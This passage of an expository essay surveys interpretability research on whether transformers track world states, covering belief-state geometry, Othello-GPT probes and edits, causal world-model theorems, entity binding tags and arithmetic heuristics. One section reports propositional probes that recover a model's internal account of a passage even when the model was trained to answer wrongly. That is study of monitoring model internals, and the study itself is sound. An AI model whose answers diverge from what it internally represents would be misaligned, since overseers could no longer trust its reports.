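| dull, fine | 0.567 | 0.540 |

The last two diaries contain the same words but require different predictions. A reader who remembers only the latest word would predict 64% after both "fine, fine" and "dull, fine", but the correct predictions are 70% and 54%. However long the diary is, the reader only needs to keep track of the probability of a good mood, because it contains all the information in the diary that helps predict the future.

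Here the belief and the next-word prediction determine each other, so a network could hardly have one without the other. In other cases, different beliefs can give the same next-word prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit is next. A reader who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next. Both should give even odds for the next digit, but for the digit after that, the first reader can be certain of a 0, while the second should give 0 a probability of one quarter.

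Training on the next symbol alone still rewards distinguishing the two cases, because the difference will matter one symbol later. This is a theorem for recurrent networks, which cannot look back at earlier symbols. A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible at every step must hold all the information from the past that bears on any part of the future. Transformers, the design behind most language models, can look back at the earlier text at every step, so they could discard the difference and work it out again when it matters. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim that transformers also hold this information as a hypothesis to test.

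### Beliefs found in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from artificial processes for which they could calculate the ideal belief after every sequence. One process had three hidden states and three symbols, so a belief consisted of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, and could be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear function from the network's 64 last-layer activations to the ideal beliefs, and its outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the function on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

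Their other process produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. The network kept these states apart, though a network that kept only what it needed to predict the next bit would have merged them. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all layers.

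These results support the hypothesis in processes with three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs, so the results don't show that the network uses them. They also don't show that the network calculates them by the update rule above. In a larger world, such as the boxes example, a full belief would need a probability for each of the 10^30 arrangements, far too many to store. If the thirty facts were independent, thirty lists of ten probabilities would represent the same belief with 300 numbers. The theory of optimal prediction specifies what information the network needs, but it doesn't imply that the network will divide that information into thirty parts.

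### The same predictions with different internals

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a test with a more recognisable world, a square grid on which a walker moves left, right, up or down and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 moves. The network predicts the next move from up to eight previous ones. The walker's position and the number of moves made determine the probabilities of all future moves. After eight moves, for example, a walker two squares to the right of the endpoint moves left with probability 0.34, right with probability 0.17, and up or down with probability 0.24 each.

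Predicting only the next move takes less information than predicting all the later moves. A walker standing on its goal is equally likely to move in any direction, regardless of the time. In a version with obstacles, three different squares allow only moves up and down, with the same odds at each square, although the odds of the walker's later moves differ.

All the transformers in the main experiments predicted as well as is mathematically possible, and did so in two stages. They first averaged the moves so far, with opposite moves cancelling out, which gives the walker's displacement divided by the time. Position and time accounted for between 86% and 99% of the variation in the activations at this stage, and were also present in the activations for the three squares that share the same next-move odds. This representation was nearly the same in networks trained with one endpoint and with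 two. Later layers converted it into the next-move odds for the one-endpoint or two-endpoint version.

The researchers then trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These predicted equally well, and probes could read position and time from them too, but this information was mixed with other information and accounted for only part of the variation in the activations. None of the recurrent networks produced a separate stage containing just the state of the world. The difference here came from the architecture, so how well a network predicts doesn't determine whether it isolates that state.

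Position is easy to represent in this world because it is the number of moves right minus the number left, and likewise for up and down. A linear probe on the raw moves would find it, so it would not count as learned under Li and colleagues' criteria. The study shows more about how networks arrange a state than about whether they can infer one that is hard to compute. It did not test the networks on walks unlike those in training.

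### Agents that succeed under many conditions

Another group of theorems assumes that an agent acts successfully. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment of causally linked variables. Someone then changes the environment, tells the agent what has changed, and lets it decide without further learning. They show that an agent that chooses well after every change of a certain broad kind must have learned a causal model of the environment.

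For example, suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, and the chance of rain is 30%. An observer tells the agent that someone will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. The chance of rain is now q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes one half when q is about 0.286. If the observer raises q gradually and the agent switches its bet to rain at 0.286, the observer can calculate the original 30% from that value, even if the agent never states it.

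Richens and Everitt prove that similar questions reveal the causal links and probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, including ones the agent can't observe. The answers also reveal the direction of causation. Records of patients may fit equally well with a disease causing a symptom or the symptom causing the disease, but a doctor who makes good decisions both after one drug suppresses the symptom and after another cures the disease must be able to tell which causes which. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally.

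The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to any variable and with random mixtures of changes, and its decision must not itself affect the environment. (The last condition excludes most of what people call agents, but Kori and Russo cite a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect it.)

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to achieve, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

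Suppose that a lever opens a door with unknown probability P. An observer offers the agent a choice between two goals: pull the lever repeatedly and have the door open at most k times, or pull it as often and have the door open more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice indicates P. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

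For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Success at longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model. For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the limit at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is more than P, so the agent may have almost no information about the event. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent must reach its goals on the next step, it can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

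In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the trained agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

Both original theorems are about agents, not word prediction, so they apply to a language model only if it succeeds as an agent across the required range of goals or changes. Nobody has shown that one does. The theorems also prove less than the phrase "contain world models" suggests. The model is information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices by asking many well-designed questions. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning. An enormous table listing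 the right action for every situation and goal would also satisfy their theorem.

The extracted model need not be compositional either. In the 2025 theorem, it is a list of probabilities for moving from one state to another, and each state is a single unit. "The key is in box 4 and box 4 is in the study" might be state 5,817, with no connection to other states in which the key is in box 4. The 2024 theorem yields separate variables with links between them, but the theorist chooses those variables in advance. A network could encode the same information in an entangled form that no simple probe can decode.

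### States that prediction does not separate

A perfect predictor must respond differently to any two histories that call for different predictions, so word counts alone cannot give perfect predictions in any process like the shopkeeper's diary. But the predictor does not have to track the true state. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate exactly the same stream of symbols, and tracking differences that never show up in the stream would not improve its predictions.

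Some differences between situations affect the text only later. Suppose a story places a key in either box 4 or box 5, then describes a garden for a page. The next word on that page is the same either way, so a transformer can ignore the key's location until someone opens a box, then look back at the earlier text. A network with limited capacity may lose the location altogether, and experiments on board games suggest that models do merge states that allow the same next moves.

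Merging may make predictions only slightly worse. In the diary example, a reader who uses only the latest word needs 0.939 bits on average to encode the next one, and one who uses the latest two needs 0.921, a reduction of about 2%. Real language models are not perfect predictors, and two models with scores that close could differ greatly in how much of the world they track.

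## Reading hidden states out of trained networks

Researchers can't tell from prediction scores how much of the world a network tracks, so they look for the world's state in its activations. They usually start with a probe, then edit the activations to see whether the network's output changes as expected.

### Fitting a probe and checking it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that has read a story about the boxes represents which room the key is in. The researcher runs the network on several thousand stories, saves the activations at the end of each, and labels them with the correct room. The network itself stays fixed. Only the probe learns, by adjusting its own weights until its answers match the labels. A linear probe computes

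p = softmax(Wz)

where z is the list of activations and W holds one row of weights per room. Each row gives its room a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities. The researcher then measures how often the probe picks the right room on held-out stories. A nonlinear probe has a small layer of its own between the activations and the scores, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

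A probe with enough weights may score well by memorising the labels, even if the network doesn't represent them. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher keeps the activations but swaps the true labels for arbitrary ones, for instance by giving each object's name a random room that stays the same in every story. Nothing in training would lead the network to represent these labels, so the probe's accuracy on them reflects its own capacity to memorise. A probe that scored 95% on the real rooms and 90% on the random ones would provide very little evidence that the network represents the real rooms.

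A probe may also succeed because the answer was already easy to read from the input. To check for this, researchers fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network, whose connection strengths are still random. This second probe's accuracy shows how much a probe can recover before the network has learned anything.

Neither control shows that the network uses the information. Kenneth Li illustrates the missing step with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window can't see an Othello board but hears two players call out their moves, and eventually it calls out legal moves itself. One player then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. Like a successful probe, this discovery doesn't prove that the crow uses the seeds. The other player then rearranges some of them, and the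 crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which is evidence that it does use them.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The parable describes an experiment on a real network. In Othello, enclosed discs change colour, so a single move can affect discs far away and in several directions. The colour of a disc therefore depends on much of the game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4, and the network was trained only to predict the next one. It was not given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error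 rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed all games starting with one of Othello's four possible first moves from the training data.

They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
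| Trained on about 110,000 human tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe was barely more accurate than the one-layer probe on the untrained network, so the extra layer alone could not have computed the board from scrambled moves.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose one square, say a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read a black disc there. Each step was

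z ← z − α ∂L/∂z

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. This is the usual method for training a network, applied to activations instead of connection strengths. They started at a middle layer and repeated the edit at every later one, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit.

If N moves were legal on the edited board, each illegal move among the network's top N predictions counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. On 1,000 edited boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

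The researchers also edited one square at a time to map which discs affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. Many other discs mattered in the network trained on tournament games, as expected if it had learned something about good play.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Because the linear probes had failed, there was some doubt about how much of the board state the two-layer probe was computing itself rather than reading from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe read the squares with 99.6% accuracy at the best layer,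 compared with about 75% for black and white.

The difference comes down to a multiplication. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is

c = t × m

If the network stores m, which marks each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, the same activations mean "black" on half of the turns and "white" on the other half. No weighted sum of the activations can correct for this, but a two-layer probe can learn to multiply m by a value for whose turn it is, which gives the disc's color. Storing m is also more convenient than storing color, because Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves and the rules are the same for both.

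The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method did. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The earlier method could search for any change that would satisfy the probe, but this one can only push along a direction fixed in advance, so its success is better evidence that the rest of the network uses the direction as the probe does. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that the directions can be built from separate parts for squares and colours.

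### Agreement between seven language models

The earlier Othello results come from one small model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on ordinary text often made them slower to learn the game. To study the models' internals without probes, Yuan and Søgaard took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games and looked for a linear map that would turn one set into the other. They consider the similarities they found "considerably stronger evidence" for a world model than the earlier work.

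A high similarity score is not strong evidence that two models share a representation of the board, because the method compares the models with each other and never with the true board. Two models that read the same moves and learn to predict the same next moves will have much in common near the output, such as the move number, the last square played and the likely next squares. These similarities would be strongest in the final layer. A shared representation of the board would also make the models similar, but its effect can't be separated from these other similarities using the score.

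The aligned models had also been trained on only 20,000 games each, and 24% to 38% of their top predicted moves were illegal on the random games. Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity listed (97.2%), yet each made illegal predictions about a third of the time. So two models can be closely aligned even when both often predict illegal moves.

The scores also need a baseline. Yuan and Søgaard's listed scores run from 69% to 97%. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) aligned two sets of board probes and found that even shuffled, meaningless probes reached a similarity of 0.68 after the best rotation. The two set-ups differ, so 0.68 can't serve as the baseline for Yuan and Søgaard's scores, but it shows how much similarity a flexible alignment can produce by itself.

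Chawla and colleagues offer a better test of whether a board representation depends on the particular symbols used. They trained one network on ordinary Othello and on a version in which every square had a different, scrambled name. The probes for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after a rotation. The researchers then fed the network a normal game, rotated its activations partway through, and let it continue. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the matching moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. In another experiment, the two games had different rules, and a probe fitted to one game could edit the network's board representation in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. Yuan and Søgaard's comparison includes no such edits, so it is weaker evidence than the original Othello-GPT experiments.

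### A board computed by many local rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board to choose moves, but not how it computes the board from the moves or the next move from the board. A programmer would write one short rule about enclosed lines and apply it after each move in all eight directions. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update its board one move at a time in this way, because that would take a layer for each move. A game can have up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers.

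A 2024 analysis of the same network concluded that it probably relies on a large collection of independent local rules, although a compact algorithm might exist alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the rules from that analysis, found in a neuron near the start of the network. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the board representation towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because the move may have enclosed a line. But the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network then have to outweigh it.

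Later neurons detect legal moves in a similarly piecemeal way. A move is legal if a run of one to six enemy discs lies between the empty square and one of the player's own discs. Across all directions and run lengths, the 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns. Many neurons respond to just a few of them, such as a particular diagonal that makes H3 playable.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons by fitting each one with a small decision tree, a series of at most four questions about the board and the last move. In one of the later layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to a chosen pattern. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions. When a different pattern made the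 same square playable, this happened in only 0.76% of positions. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one from later work, a circuit that carries changes of ownership from one move to the next without following local rules of this kind.

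The network may not always need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that it sometimes identifies all of them in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board becomes correct. This starts about halfway through a game and becomes more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough as the board fills up, because fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be playable. Editing the internal board still changed late-game predictions as expected, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so any such shortcuts seem to operate alongside the board representation.

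Othello-GPT fits both "world model" and "bag of heuristics", though people sometimes present these as rival descriptions. It uses a representation of the board, which it seems to compute and apply largely through heuristics. Its discs are recombinable, since an edit to one works even on impossible boards. Its rules seem much less recombinable. A neuron that has learned about one diagonal leading to H3 doesn't help with the same diagonal one square to the left, so the network has to learn that case separately. These separately learned cases resemble the pasted copies of code to which Kumar and colleagues compare fractured networks.

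Rules learned case by case should be least reliable where the cases are rare or complicated. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% by move 58. That fits the expectation but doesn't show which rules fail. (They also note that behavioural tests have caught the tournament-trained network treating the same board differently after different openings.)

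### Situations described in text and code

Researchers can't look up the true state of the world after every word of ordinary text, as they can after every move in a board game, so experiments on language begin with small worlds whose state is known. The beakers that Andreas describes come from 2021 work by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who fine-tuned two language models on synthetic texts. Their probes did only modestly better than assuming that nothing had changed. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who cite this work as a forerunner of Othello-GPT, conclude that the models encoded the state "at least weakly".

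A program determines every intermediate state exactly, so Jin and Rinard could check their probes against the grids that a simulated robot passes through, even though those grids never appeared in the training text. However, the activations also contain the program, so a flexible probe could learn to carry out a few instructions itself. One suitable control is to keep the activations but change what the instructions mean, for example by swapping "move" and "turn left", and then fit a new probe to the resulting grids. A probe that executes the program itself should work with either set of meanings. If the network has already computed the real grids, the probe for the real meanings should be more accurate.

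In both cases, the model was trained or tuned on the small world in question. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for facts about the real world in Llama-2, which was trained on general text. They gave it the names of places and historical figures, one at a time, and fitted linear probes to its activations at the end of each name. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places, and the year of death of historical figures, for names not used in the fitting. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models learn a more coherent representation of reality rather than just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

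### How much of the map word counts explain

Barenholtz reran these tests with static word embeddings, which only summarise which words tend to appear near each other. The embeddings yielded rough coordinates, and averages of the word vectors in a person's name accounted for 42 to 57% of the variation in year of death. These averages are at a disadvantage because the vector for "George" combines everyone called George, while a language model can often distinguish between them using the full name.

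To remove this handicap, Barenholtz used vectors that belong to individual Wikipedia articles, so the name needs no processing. Each vector summarises the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. These vectors matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates, and Llama-2-7B on year of death. The comparison covers the 89% of places and 63% of people for which such vectors exist. Much of the larger models' advantage over averaged word vectors therefore comes from identifying who or what a name refers to, which is a real ability but different from having a map or a timeline.

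Barenholtz also compared the probes with a simple baseline that assigns each person the average year of death for their century. This baseline can score well overall without ordering people within a century. As with places and countries, the language models' advantage lay mainly in choosing the right century, and no representation ordered people well within one. A usable timeline would need to do that, just as a usable map would need to show which of two towns in France is further north.

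The theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* suggests why coarse information comes through more strongly. Suppose that two words for times of year appear together less often the further apart they are in the calendar, with the frequency falling off exponentially. Word embeddings then represent the time of year as a sum of waves. In the limit of many evenly spaced words, the wave that completes n cycles per year has a size proportional to

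a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly the frequency falls off. With σ = 1, the fifth wave is only about a fifth as large as the first. The first wave separates summer from winter, while the later ones carry the finer detail. The same paper shows that a probe for historical years becomes more precise as it gets access to more of the fast waves. The analogy with places inside a country is tempting, but the formula covers only positions along a single line or circle.

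The researchers also removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circle of months survived in embeddings of moderate size. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often many other words appear, and these words are enough to preserve the order of the months. So the circle reflects a hidden variable, the season, that influences a large part of the vocabulary, and doesn't depend on a stored list of which months occur together.

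This makes the gap between "superficial statistics" and "a representation of reality" smaller than Gurnee and Tegmark's question implies. Barenholtz's objection doesn't apply to the Othello result in the same way, because Brodjian and colleagues' linear probe read the board better from the trained network than from the raw moves, and edits to the network's internal board worked. Barenholtz's comparison doesn't include evidence from interventions, so it leaves open that Llama-2 might still use its rough map.

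### What a failed probe or a successful edit leaves open

A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information. In 2022, Li and colleagues reasonably concluded from their failed linear probes that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". They were wrong because they had probed for black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that computes gravity, in which a neuron stores the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher probing for distance would call this representation nonlinear, although the square is the quantity that appears in Newton's law. Researchers can only test for descriptions they think of, and a network may use one that nobody has thought of.

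A successful probe does not by itself show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether a move breaks the rules, and whether it does so because the square is occupied, the move encloses nothing or the player is moving out of turn. They have not yet tested whether pushing the activations in the directions the probes found changes the network's predictions. The information could be a by-product of tracking the board, with no role of its own in choosing moves.

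Edits to a large language model's activations are harder to judge than edits to Othello-GPT's. The Gradient notes that the board's form and the game's rules were known in advance, and that the board contains everything in the past moves that matters for the next one. Researchers can therefore calculate the full set of correct predictions after changing one disc. For a model trained on general text, they know only a small part of the state it might be tracking. They can edit its activations to represent the key as being in the study and then ask where the key is, but they have no complete list of the other answers that should change.

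## How networks tie properties to objects and reuse parts

Binding means recording which property or role belongs to which object. To represent "the red cube and the blue ball", a network must record which colour goes with which shape, because "the blue cube and the red ball" contains the same colours and shapes. For over half a century, researchers have puzzled over how brains and machines do this. Image generators sometimes fail at it. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) mentions pictures in which a dog and a cat both end up wearing sunglasses and a sun-hat.

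### Why adding word vectors fails

Suppose that a network represents each word by two numbers:

red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), cube = (1, 1), ball = (1, −1)

The simplest way to represent a phrase is to add up the lists of numbers that represent its words. Both phrases then come out as (6, 3), because the order of addition makes no difference. They would still have identical sums if the lists were longer.

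Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, multiplies each property by its object before adding. The tensor product of two lists contains every product of a number from one list and a number from the other. With a semicolon between rows, the red cube and the blue ball give

[1 1; 2 2] + [3 −3; 1 −1] = [4 −2; 3 1]

while the blue cube and the red ball give

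[3 3; 1 1] + [1 −1; 2 −2] = [4 2; 3 −1]

We recover the cube's colour by multiplying each row by the cube's numbers, adding up the row and dividing by 2, which is the sum of the squares of the cube's numbers. The first grid gives (1, 2), which is red, and the second gives (3, 1), which is blue.

The answer is exact because the lists for cube and ball are at right angles, so the ball's colour cancels out. With only two numbers per list, no more than two shapes can be at right angles to each other. If we add a green cone to the scene, with cone = (1, 0), the same calculation for the cube gives red plus half of green. Storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap is called superposition, and it causes this kind of interference. Tensor products also take up a lot of space. With 100 numbers per word, a pair such as key and box needs 10,000 numbers, and a triple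 such as key, box and room needs a million.

Smolensky began working on tensor products in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". His method multiplies the same vector for "dogs" by one vector when dogs are chasing and by another when they are being chased. This proves that a network can hold recombinable structure, but not that training produces it. Training apparently did produce it in Othello-GPT, since Lee and colleagues could build the network's directions for the board from separate parts for squares and colours.

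### Binding tags in language models

Language models seem to have a cheaper method. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA short passages that place, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one without naming either city, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag to its representation of each person and country, with matching tags for items that belong together:

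activations at "France" = vector for France + country tag for pair 1

To answer the question, the model looks up the country whose tag matches Bob's. Addition is enough because a transformer keeps separate activations for every word, so the tagged France and the tagged Thailand are never added together.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the facts. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over 500 samples, which cancelled out the particular names and countries. They then swapped the tags by adding the difference to one item and subtracting it from the other. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

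| Change to the activations | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as it should. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The tags also work outside the task they come from. In passages with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and inserted ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruits, 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with tags from short biographies. Guessing would score about a third. So the tag is to some extent a reusable part, separate from the things it links. They also found a question-answering task in which the model binds in a different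 way.

### Reading out whole relations

Finding "red" with one probe and "cube" with another doesn't show that the network represents the cube as red. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that linear probes are not enough to test for binding, because separating all possible combinations could require an enormous number of dimensions.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gets around this by comparing pairs of words. Its passages describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Simple probes first pick out the names, countries, jobs and foods. A similarity measure then assigns each country, job and food to the name whose tag best matches its own. The measure uses only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. To find those dimensions, the researchers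 erased the tags, which left the model guessing between the two people. They then calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country would jointly restore the right answer.

They fitted the probes only on simple template sentences. Each score below is the number of facts in both the extracted list and the true list, divided by the number in either.

| Passages | Probes | Asking the model |
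|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training the model to answer these wrongly | 0.68 | 0.00 |

When 50 random dimensions replaced the chosen ones, the score on template sentences fell to 0.33. A probe would get the same score if it found every country, job and food but assigned half of them to the wrong person.

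Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a passage faithfully even when their answers do not reflect it. The "opposite" result is only modest evidence for this, since a model has to work out the right answer to avoid it. The Spanish result is stronger evidence, because neither the passage nor the question contains an instruction to answer wrongly. The scores also make the probes look slightly better than they are. The probes got all six facts right in only 55% of the English stories, compared with 93% for asking the model. The similarity measure had trouble telling a second person from a third, and nobody in these passages moves house or changes jobs, so the probes were not tested on facts that change.

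### Where retrieval breaks as pairs multiply

A list with more pairs shows how a model uses its tags. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model could locate pie in the second pair and take the name from there, look for the name linked to "pie", or follow a pointer directly to "Ann". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) calls these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

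To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers ran a model on two lists, arranged so that each mechanism would produce a different answer, and copied the activations at the last word from one run into the other. With 20 groups of items, position largely determined the answer near either end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the copied position, which suggests that the positional mechanism is imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms help to correct this. A formula combining all three matched the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, while position alone scored 0.44. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

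This can be consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the tagged items to different positions in the text had little effect. They tested lists of two, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues mean the order of the pairs, which a tag could record wherever its word ends up. Feng and colleagues found that their 50 dimensions partly capture order. Feng and Steinhardt also found that models confuse tags that lie close together. If neighbouring pairs get similar tags, a long list should produce mistakes between neighbours, which is roughly what Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw.

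*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs 30 open models could handle. It defines a model's threshold as the number of pairs at which recall falls below the midpoint between the model's score on a single pair and chance. The median threshold was 3 for models built with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Size alone made little difference among the older Pythia models, whose thresholds stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Unrelated text also hurt recall. With eight pairs and 256 tokens of filler before the question, each of the eight models tested was right less than a third of the time. These models are small by current standards, so the thresholds shouldn't be read as limits on the best systems.

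A model may still hold facts that it fails to recall. If it answers 60% of questions correctly without guessing, it may have kept only 60% of the pairs and retrieved all of those, or kept every pair and retrieved only 60%. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the recall score is the same in both cases. Even a model that recalls every pair may have no rule for what happens when a box moves. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of all seven boxes in the final activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model either, so a larger model doesn't necessarily combine the facts into one record.

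### Whether the parts are shared

A probe can read a property from a network's activations with perfect accuracy even if the network doesn't store that property in a form it can recombine with others. Suppose a network has 100 units, one for each combination of ten colours and ten shapes. A linear probe can detect "red" by adding up the activations of the ten red units. But whatever the network has learned to do with red cubes depends on the red-cube unit, so it has to learn about red cones from scratch.

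Arithmetic is a good place to look for shared parts because the method taught in school applies the same few rules to every column of digits. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step. In Llama3-8B, a few components copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the later layers then each make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range.

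Several neurons can identify the answer together. Suppose two other neurons favour results from 140 to 165 and results ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers, and they could match 91% of those neurons to a simple rule of this sort. They call the result a "bag of heuristics". From the sixteenth layer onwards, a linear probe could also read the correct answer from the model's activations, but this doesn't show how piecemeal the calculation is.

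The model does reuse these rules. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of subtractions, but it doesn't help with results between 350 and 380. A rule about columns of digits would apply to both ranges. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were important only for that operator, but this is weak evidence of duplication because adding and multiplying are different tasks. A better test would be whether the model uses the same neurons to add prices in a story as to add bare numbers.

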